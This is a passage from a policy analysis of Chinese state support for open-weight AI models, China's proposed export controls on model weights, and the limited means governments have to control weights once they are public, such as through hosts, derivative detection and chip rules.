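The central government is trying to ease the shortage of computing power by sharing existing capacity. It is building a national network to connect data centres, so that a company in Beijing could use idle machines in a distant province. Under a related programme that began in 2022, it steers heavy computing to the west of the country, where electricity is cheaper. In the Five-Year Plan, it promises a system to monitor and schedule computing power nationwide, more government leasing of capacity, and lower costs for small and medium-sized companies.

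The network partly compensates for earlier poor planning. Osaji writes that local governments rushed to build data centres without a realistic idea of local demand or electricity supply, and that the central government took control of where they go. With a good connection, a data centre in the wrong place can still run training jobs sent from elsewhere, but the network can't supply the advanced chips that Chinese companies are unable to buy.

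Osaji thinks China's open models depend partly on cheap computing. A developer earns less from a model that people can download, so it needs to keep its costs down. This is plausible, though cheaper computing also raises the profit on a closed model.

### Payments that depend on openness

Some public funding depends on openness. The clearest national example is a research programme run by the New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Project Office. In its 2026 call for projects, the office states that the results of every task "should strengthen" open source and use within China. The call covers six tasks over two years, including software agents that propose hypotheses and design experiments. Applicants have good reason to publish their work, but the wording does not require them to release weights, and the call is not intended to fund general-purpose chatbots.

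Local schemes pay for different things:

- **Datasets.** The Shenzhen Municipal Government offers 400,000 to 1 million yuan to a company that opens a large collection of training data, for example 60 million pieces of text or 2,000 hours of audio or video. Longgang, one of the city's districts, repays 20% of the cost of producing open data, up to 300,000 yuan a year.
- **Communities.** The Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology (2025) supports open-source communities for AI and robotics. They must host their code publicly, under a licence that lets others use, change and distribute it.
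- **First sales.** Beijing plans to reward the first commercial product built on an open-source project that meets a need in an important industry, with a percentage of what the buyer paid, according to Yang, in *北京将实现100个行业大模型落地应用*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The city also encourages hosting platforms to give extra resources to projects that publish there first.

Beijing's reward pays developers when their models are used. A developer can easily post a weak model to collect a prize, but finding a customer willing to pay for one is harder. Shanghai uses a cruder filter, the number of downloads. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) required at least 10,000 when it invited companies to put forward open models and datasets for recognition.

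Closed models also qualify for other prizes that look like rewards for openness. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年人工智能行业大模型应用落地支持办事指南* offers 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million yuan for industry models that a company has developed itself and "publicly released". The Chinese phrase can describe an ordinary product launch, and the judges score the model on its quality and market success. Chongqing's economic commission (2025) pays 500,000 yuan when a company first registers a generative model with the internet regulator, and Longgang pays up to 500,000 yuan per registered model.

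The sums are also small. The largest of Shenzhen's dataset prizes is worth roughly $140,000, which would not persuade any company to give away a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to develop.

### Laboratories and platforms

The Chinese state funds open models most directly through public laboratories. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) names the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab among the public institutions in Chinese AI. The first two publish their work on ModelScope, China's largest platform for open models. Public laboratories have less need to recover their costs from customers, so publishing is an easier decision for them than for a company such as Moonshot. But the models at the centre of the American dispute come from companies.

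Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, founded ModelScope in November 2022. In an April 2026 report, ModelScope claims more than 25 million users and 170,000 models, and says it has offered over 100 million hours of free chip time. That time would be worth $20 million even at a tenth of the $2 an hour that a good AI chip costs to rent. It is hard to say how much of this to count as state support, since Alibaba is a private company whose cloud business gains when developers get used to its tools.

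The government also has its own platforms. In July 2025 it introduced AI Huanxin, which the state-owned operator China Mobile leads under the guidance of the agency that supervises state companies. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) describes it as an open-source platform where companies, universities and individual developers can get AI resources. An industry ministry official quoted in China Electronics News (2026) said the country's national-level open-source AI community had more than 11 million users and hosted more than 70,000 models.

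Chinese platforms make released models more useful, but they don't change a company's reasons for releasing a model. They also make Chinese developers less dependent on Hugging Face, an American company. If the US government pressed Hugging Face to remove K3, people could still download it from a server in China.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The UN secretary-general attended. China had been promoting the organization for a year as a way to give developing countries a larger role in AI and its rules.

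Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes WAICO as an institution to spread Chinese AI abroad. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. A country that can't afford to train a large model could use WAICO to find a Chinese one and people who know how to adapt it.

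Xi's specific promises that week committed only China and mostly concerned training and applications. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. It will set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. Xi did not promise to publish any model or keep one open. The courses could still spread the use of Chinese open models, because engineers who learn on Qwen or DeepSeek will probably keep using them at home.

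Chinese models were spreading well before WAICO existed, including in rich countries. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly paid for by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Another model with Japanese public funding is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The developers needed a strong base model and could download one without a treaty.

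So WAICO probably matters less for distribution than for standards and political ties. A government that has joined an organisation based in Shanghai and sent its officials there for training may find it harder to exclude Chinese models later. Homeland Security News Wire adds that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. China can hardly ration weights that are already public, but it could decide which countries get its next models or get help running them.

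### Do subsidies make companies publish?

The Chinese state does not seem to be using its larger payments to get companies to publish their models. The compute vouchers do not require publication, and the national AI fund is for companies along the whole supply chain, most of which have no model to publish. The money that does depend on openness goes to datasets, communities and research projects.

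Officials seem to have embraced the practice of releasing open models after it was already working. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the same month the ministries set up the AI fund, so the fund can't have paid for it. The AI Plus plan came seven months after R1, and Xi's speech came a year and a half after it.

Public figures say little about what the best-known developers have received from the state. The large sums that are known come from private sources:

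- **DeepSeek** grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. That one round would be larger than the whole national AI fund.
- **Alibaba** can pay for Qwen out of its own business. RAND counts it among the companies that together are investing tens of billions of dollars in AI.
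- **Moonshot** relies on investors and on sales of hosted access, and may be heading for a stock-market listing.

All three may also have received vouchers, tax relief or local grants, and state money may have reached Moonshot through venture funds. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of their costs any such support covers.

The companies' own choices are better evidence, and in three cases the developer opened or closed its model when doing so suited its business. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and opened later ones after the first failed to attract users. Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after Xi had publicly encouraged open source, when political support for openness was at its strongest, yet it used a stricter licence than before and asked for more money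 from those who host the model.

Chinese developers have especially strong commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. They are short of chips, and many foreign customers won't send them their data, so a company that wants those customers almost has to publish. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that the United States has no good competitor in the "controllable and cheap market segment".

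Outside developers also do unpaid work on an open model by adapting it to new chips and languages, finding its faults and building products that need it. According to People's Daily, the display maker BOE trained its factory model on top of Chinese open models and uses it to detect defects and plan repairs. The base model's developer may earn nothing directly from that, but it gains a reference customer and probably a buyer for later services. None of this requires a subsidy, and companies elsewhere have made similar calculations. Meta was behind OpenAI when it published Llama, as was Mistral when it published its first models.

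The commercial case for open models is weak on revenue. The Business Times cites OpenRouter figures in which Chinese models lead by volume of use but attract the most spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. Developers can build sustainable businesses on hosting, agents and fine-tuning, as People's Daily insists, but other hosts can sell the same model without having paid to train it. Moonshot is using its licence to try to recover some of the income that goes to other hosts, and Webster and Xu expect the licence to lead to revenue-sharing agreements.

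Subsidies could still matter indirectly, because a company with cheaper computing and patient investors can afford to give its product away for longer. This is the strongest form of Osaji's argument. Developers may also like to be seen doing what the president encourages, since regulators cracked down on Alibaba and other internet companies only a few years ago. Lim and Wen sensibly write that the openness of Chinese models fits Xi's message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design".

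On this evidence, state support helps explain why China has so many capable developers, but commercial motives better explain why they publish their models. Cutting the subsidies probably wouldn't make Chinese companies close their models, and continuing the subsidies wouldn't stop a company from closing a model if it could earn more that way. Beijing could change this by making its larger payments conditional on publication. It has also begun to consider limits on what foreigners may use, which would work against open publication.

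### Waste, bubbles and solar panels

Critics inside and outside China think much of the money is wasted. RAND singles out AI chips, which often go to companies that don't use them efficiently, and notes that even massive spending can't quickly overcome American controls on chips and chipmaking machines. It still judges the state's support favourably overall, finding that private companies drive most of the progress and that the state gives an already strong sector more talent and capital.

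Many Chinese investors worry about a bubble. Valuations have grown faster than sales, and money is concentrated in a few fashionable fields. Wang writes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. The guidance funds are supposed to be patient, with horizons of 15 to 20 years, but in practice they are much less patient. National managers usually hand investment decisions to regional governments and private firms, which shortens the horizon.

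Wang replies that this is roughly how Chinese industrial policy works. The state used similar funding to build its solar and electric-car industries. Too many companies entered, prices collapsed and many companies failed, but the survivors now sell to the world. A government that cares more about having the industry than about its return on each company may accept what looks like a bubble to an investor.

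This argument has some merit, but it would allow almost any number of bankruptcies to count as a sign of success. Wang herself says the outcome depends on how the funds are deployed. Cars are also an imperfect comparison, because BYD gets paid for every car it sells abroad, while a developer may earn very little from an open model even if people all over the world download it. The surviving companies might therefore still need state money, or might stop publishing their models.

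Open weights reduce the waste when a subsidised developer fails. A bankrupt solar company's factory may end up as scrap, but anyone, including competitors, can go on using a good model that a failed developer has published. Many of those users will be abroad, so a Chinese city that pays half of a developer's computing bill may also be paying for part of a start-up's product in California.

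## What limits does China place on open models?

China has regulated chatbots since 2023, but until recently its AI rules barely covered the publication of weights. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed export controls on the strongest models. They also ordered companies to register such exports in advance, starting that day.

### Rules for services in China

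The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since August 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, whether through an app or a programming interface. The provider must use lawful training data and exclude content that Chinese law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. If the service could influence public opinion, a category that regulators interpret broadly, the provider must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

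A national standard in force since November 2025 makes these duties more concrete. According to 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта* (2025), which relays the Wall Street Journal, at least 96% of training material must count as safe. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of test prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers. The standard is formally a recommendation, but chatbot companies can hardly ignore it because regulators use it when deciding on registrations.

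The measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Moonshot apparently didn't need the regulator's approval under them to post Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, because a file on a foreign website is not a service to the Chinese public.

If a company in Chengdu downloads K3 and builds a public homework helper on it, the company becomes the provider and is responsible for what the helper writes, even though it did not train the model. The measures would not apply if the company used K3 only to sort its own invoices. They place duties on whoever offers the service to the public, whereas EU law places most of its duties for such models on the original developer.

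The content rules still affect the weights that foreigners download, because most Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China and have little reason to train a separate model for export. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release. People abroad can remove it with further training, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025.

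### Guidance and draft standards

Other official texts deal with open release more directly, but they don't yet bind developers. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 as guidance, with no penalties. The framework warns that flaws in a base model can spread to models built on it, and that open models can help criminals train malicious ones.

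According to Homeland Security News Wire, China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. In early November the ministry announced that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

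In China, a recommended standard can be binding in practice if officials check compliance before granting permission, as they do with chatbots. Developers that only post weights abroad have not needed such permission. Export licensing could introduce that requirement, but nobody has announced a plan to tie licences to such a standard.

| Text | Legal force in early December 2026 | What it means for publishing weights |
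|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Little directly; they cover public services in China |
| Standard on training data and refusals (2025) | Recommended, but used in registration | Shapes models that also serve the Chinese public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Names the risks of open release |
| Planning ministry's link to compliance | Policy | No separate duty reported |
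| Rules on releasing and reusing open models | Being drafted | None yet |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding | Developers of listed technology register before an export |
| Revised export catalogue (October 2026) | Proposal | The strongest new releases would need a licence |

### Can export-control law cover weights?

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for a longer list of others. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the current version. The government can add to the catalogue without a new law. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times article *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*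 (2026).

The October proposal, Announcement No. 48, would add 23 AI technologies, including the "core technology" of large models. This covers weights as well as source code, architecture designs and key checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

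- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

The first test uses the same threshold as California's law, and no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. Four already meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The second test covers mixture-of-experts models like K3, which Chinese developers favour and which a test of training compute alone can miss. But the law firm Han Kun has asked how officials would count such a model's parameters, according to The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*. K3 is 40% above the threshold if they count all 2.8 trillion parameters, but at only about a twentieth of it if they count just the 104 billion active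 ones.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict, because the draft doesn't name the rankings. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in October. If officials accept that marketplace as a ranking, a lightweight, cheap model could need a licence because it is popular.

Training data can also bring a smaller model under the rules. The draft would restrict models trained on "important data", which the internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Models trained on the more sensitive "core data" could not leave China at all. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, explains that this could apply to a set of weights even if the data itself never leaves the country. The draft makes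 an exception when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data.

### What the proposal does with open releases

The draft excludes AI technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The new controls would therefore not cover K3 or the other models already on Hugging Face.

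A new release of a restricted model would need a licence, but an "automatic" one. The Commerce Ministry told the press that the procedure would allow exports more or less as soon as a company reports them, and that the aim is to support open-source innovation. Unlike American export rules, which do not cover publication, the Chinese draft treats it as an export that officials expect to permit. This would give them a record of each release and a chance to object.

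It is unclear how automatic the licence would be. China has issued automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, usually within ten working days, but Colville writes that no procedure exists for technology. A wait of ten working days would hardly harm a developer. The greater risk is that officials might later delay or refuse a licence they now promise to grant at once.

Automatic licences would also be available only for restricted technology. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists prohibited items, including AI that writes malicious code, disguises it from defences and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A developer whose model fit that description might have no lawful way to publish it. Yet if someone did publish it, the exclusion for public technology would apparently cover every later copy. The draft doesn't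 explain how these provisions interact.

According to the ministry's statement, the controls do not cover paid use through an interface, app or website, even for a restricted model. Installing such a model on servers abroad counts as an export, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have asked whether they may run their best models on foreign-owned servers. One person briefed on the talks told Reuters that, at worst, developers might have to keep separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model.

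This favours hosted access over published weights, at least for new and very strong models. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China could use these easier exports to favour friendly countries when it licenses a model for particular customers, but not when a developer posts the weights for everyone.

### The registration rule already in force

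The licensing rules are still a proposal, but registration has been compulsory since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, an exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, authorises its use abroad, or lets a foreign company take control of it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of authorising use abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for a registration requirement like this in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what should require a licence.

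The announcement doesn't explicitly list free publication among the triggers, but the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. On 22 October a social-media account of the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). If the post is accurate, registration took them less than a week.

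Public comments on the catalogue closed on 15 November, and a source told Reuters to expect adoption by the end of the year. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still describes a proposal. ChinaTalk observes that developers have an incentive to publish before the final rule arrives, because anything they release by then will already be public.

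### Will Beijing restrict the strongest releases?

The debate began before the draft. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Industry participants warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt adoption of Chinese companies' models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

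Researchers who expected restrictions mostly cited the risks of hacking and biological weapons. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) that as open models approached the risk level of Anthropic's Mythos, China might find them too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, similarly said in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that Beijing would have to accept that some models would eventually become dangerous.

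Webster thinks Beijing had not decided by August what limits to place on open models, based on his reading of Xi's July speech, which called for both open source and control. The 2023 measures likewise commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Officials accept that these two goals can conflict but insist on pursuing both. They could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 and didn't, so Webster concludes that they did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

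He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. A dissident would need expensive hardware to run the best models at full capacity, and would still have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write. He considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more likely trigger. CrowdStrike researchers reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

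*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. This older theory gives no clear prediction for the period after DeepSeek's success, because Beijing felt strong but the economy was weak, and the usual pressures conflicted for the first time since 2017. The October draft seems to reflect both pressures, since it asserts control over the best models but promises to let developers keep publishing them.

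The best evidence that China has not turned against open models is that its companies kept releasing strong ones. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after the July talks. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration became compulsory, and at 2.8 trillion parameters it is the kind of model the draft describes. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can stop such releases, though it is not doing so now. That seems right, because once the catalogue is in force, officials could hold up a release by delaying a licence, without a new law.

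### Has a laboratory kept its best model closed for the state?

Alibaba is the main possible case of China limiting an open model. It kept its top model proprietary for the first time in spring 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then published theirs. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Webster takes these later releases as a sign that Alibaba was following its own strategy. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it has an obvious reason to offer its best model only on its own servers.

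By mid-November Alibaba had also launched its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. No public evidence shows that officials asked for this, though Ding and Anderson present it alongside the government's warnings about AI risk, and the timing suggests a possible link. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro the same month makes a general order unlikely, but a private request to one company is still possible. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu has moved the other way, from keeping its models closed to publishing the weights of some flagship models.

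The government's influence may show more clearly in what the models can do. Tencent removed hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. The proposed ban on exporting offensive cyber tools gives both companies a good reason to do this. The published draft can't fully explain Moonshot's decision, because the company was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft appeared, and must have trained the model earlier. But Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance, since the Commerce Ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft.

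## Can any country's rules reach weights that are already public?

China's proposed export controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. American export rules similarly exclude published information. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model but cannot recover existing copies. None of the three governments therefore has a direct way to control weights once they are public.

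A country's rules may still control some of the people who handle a model after its weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is roughly a company that many users depend on and that a government can find. Kimi K3 has more chokepoints than most open models because it needs a lot of hardware and Moonshot wants money from the companies that host it.

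### From Moonshot to the download site

Before the weights are published, the developer is the easiest party to regulate, but a rule at that stage delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. A developer could also evade such a rule by publishing from another country, and an employee or a thief could leak the weights. The Chinese government did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights, and no other government could have.

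Developers can also set their own limits. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). The criteria may affect DeepSeek's next models, but not V4, which people already have.

Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face, an American site that the US government could order to delete them or to check who downloads them. Deletion would stop casual users and make the model harder to find, but it would also push honest users towards copies from strangers, who may have tampered with them. It would be easy to evade, because anyone who has the weights can upload them again in a country that allows it. K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to send over a fast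 office connection.

Identity checks would leave the weights online but no longer open to everyone. Just Security warns that they would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse by people inside the country. A site could at least refuse known criminals, but the check fails as soon as one approved user shares a copy.

### The cloud company

Most people will use K3 through a host rather than download it, and a host can see their requests, filter them and close accounts. This gives hosts much of the control that Moonshot gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A law requiring hosts to do so would reduce customers' privacy somewhat, and a determined attacker could avoid it by using a host abroad or running the model on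 rented machines.

To get K3 off American clouds altogether, the US government could forbid the agreement that the model's licence requires large hosts to make. Besides sanctions, Webster and Xu point to the ICTS rule, which lets the Commerce Department block "transactions" with companies from "foreign adversary" countries when it sees a national security risk. Commerce has hardly used the rule so far.

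A model is harder to restrict if hosts can download it without an agreement. Peter Harrell, an export-control expert who worked in the Biden administration, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit such use, since a download could count as an exempt transfer of "information".

The licence also covers fewer companies than it first seems to. According to The Indian Express, it defines "model as a service" as giving third parties "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". It excludes products that use K3 only inside particular features, and services that only relay requests to another host. For example, the maker of an accounting program could run K3 on its own servers and sell the program to thousands of firms without signing an agreement with Moonshot.

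A ban on the agreement would also work only if hosts respected the licence. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot and an American host kept selling K3 without an agreement, the host would be breaching Moonshot's terms. But to enforce them, Moonshot would have to sue in an American court while under American sanctions, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. To be sure of removing K3, the government would probably have to forbid the hosting itself, which would again face Harrell's objection.

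Beijing also has some control over the same kind of agreement, at least for new models. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before licensing listed technology abroad, according to ChinaTalk. If China starts requiring government permission rather than registration, either Beijing or Washington could block a contract between a Chinese developer and an American cloud company.

### The private copy

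A company can run K3 for its own use without signing anything, paying anything or sending Moonshot any data. A government can reach such a company only through some other relationship, for example as its customer or regulator.

The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek works this way. It doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But many federal contractors must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek products in their work for civilian agencies. If they find any, they have three business days to report it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

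This puts little burden on the government and more on contractors, who have to ask about every model inside every tool. A dishonest contractor could rename the file, and an offline copy sends no traffic to DeepSeek that would reveal it. The order works mainly because contractors don't want to lose federal business.

Private use of K3 is somewhat easier to police than private use of a small model, because few organisations have enough chips to run it. A regulator could in principle write to many of those with private copies. But a data centre that rents out chips doesn't normally know which models its customers run. People can also compress a model to run on less hardware, usually with some loss of quality. And the users whom governments worry about most, such as criminals and foreign intelligence services, would ignore a regulator's letter.

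### Who made this model?

A rule against a model is easy to avoid if it stops applying once somebody retrains and renames the model. Rules therefore tend to cover derivative models too, so an authority has to establish whether one model came from another.

When the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, it said it had started from models in the open-source community and added its own bilingual data, according to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026). It did not say which models. Huxiu reports that within hours developers opened the configuration file, a short text that tells software how to load the weights, and found DeepSeek V3 named as the model type.

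Rakuten had also left out DeepSeek's MIT licence, which allows anyone to retrain and rebrand a model but requires them to keep the copyright notice. Rakuten added the notice only after users pointed out that it was missing, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026), which relays a Chinese news site. Some users had become suspicious earlier because the model mentioned China's claim to islands that Japan administers. That is weak evidence of Chinese origin, since a model trained anywhere might mention both sides' claims.

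The Saudi company HUMAIN had a similar experience in September, when it presented HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, the same numbers as the Chinese model MiniMax M3. The man who had announced it then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

An authority couldn't rely on clues like these. Anyone can edit a configuration file, and a matching design doesn't prove that the weights are related. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, closely follows the design of DeepSeek V3, but Moonshot trained it from scratch.

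Comparing the weights themselves gives much better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. A developer could try to hide the resemblance by rearranging the model's internal parts in ways that don't affect its answers, but an examiner who suspects this can try to reverse it.

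The comparison requires both models' weights. Anyone can download Rakuten's model, but Cursor's Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Kimi K2.5, is available only as a service. An authority would have to demand the weights or training records from Anysphere, or accept the company's own account. Anysphere's licence from Moonshot isn't much help because, according to BestHub, K2.5's terms only require very large products to display the model's name.

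Distillation is even harder to prove, because the new model contains none of the old one's weights. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, Anthropic's account logs probably contain better evidence of it than a regulator could find by examining K3.

In one such case, South Korea reportedly removed the internet company Naver from its national model programme for using pre-trained components that were not independent (National Law Review). The companies in the programme wanted public support and so had a reason to cooperate, which is an advantage most regulators lack.

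### How much retraining makes it a new model?

The civilian DeepSeek order has no threshold. It covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which plainly includes Rakuten AI 3.0, no matter how much Japanese text Rakuten added. Rakuten released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a contractor might build on it thinking it was Japanese and still have to report it. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders with different definitions, and the civilian one is broader, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The same product could therefore be forbidden in one part of the government and allowed in another.

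Other rules use compute. The EU's guidelines draw the line at a third of the original compute. The former American diffusion rule drew it much higher for closed models built on published ones, at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher, as Mondaq describes it. That rule applied only to models above 10^26 operations, but the two lines give very different answers if one borrows them as tests of descent:

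| Original model | Estimated training compute | A third of the original (EU) | 10^25 operations or 10% (former US rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^25, or 1.7 times the original |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 3 to 7 × 10^24 | 10^25, or half to all of the original |

If Anysphere had spent as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot spent on K2.5, Anysphere would count as the provider of a new model under the European measure, but Composer 2 would still be a version of K2.5 under the American one.

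Neither number suits every purpose. Homeland Security's reasons for the DeepSeek order include the transfer of government data to China and exposure to security flaws. A derivative that runs offline on an agency's own machines sends no data to China, even if its weights are unchanged. But a hidden flaw could survive extensive retraining in Japanese. For that risk, it would make more sense to test the finished model for the flaw than to count operations.

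Moonshot's K3 licence takes the opposite approach from a compute threshold. The licence, which Willison quotes, requires large hosts to have an agreement before they use "the Software or its derivative works" commercially. A large host would still need the agreement if it retrained K3 and sold it under another name, so a government that blocked the agreement would also reach hosted derivatives.

A rule covering every model derived from a restricted one would apply to a very large number of models. Alibaba's Qwen is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. The publication also warns that a "sovereign" national model built on an American or Chinese base inherits that base's legal exposure. A ban on all models derived from Qwen would affect Singapore's SEA-LION and the UAE's K2 Think, although American policy does not target either country.

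### The chip supplier

Everyone who runs K3 needs chips, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The Commerce Department's November rule uses this dependence to restrict access to computing power. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. An Nvidia H100 is rated at a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

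At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 760 H100s would need one to two years to train a model like K3. That would seriously handicap a company that launched K3's successor three months after K3. But the same 760 chips could run about a dozen copies of K3, at the recommended 64 chips each. And a bank in Frankfurt that wants to run K3 isn't covered, because the rule depends on who uses the computing power, regardless of which model is running. Chip controls can therefore slow the next Chinese model much more than they can limit the use of one already released.

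The rule does reach customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies. If Moonshot paid a firm in Singapore to run K3 for Moonshot's users, the rule would probably cover the firm's chips. It is less clear whether the rule covers a firm that sells K3 to its own customers and pays Moonshot a share of the revenue, an arrangement that K3's licence encourages.

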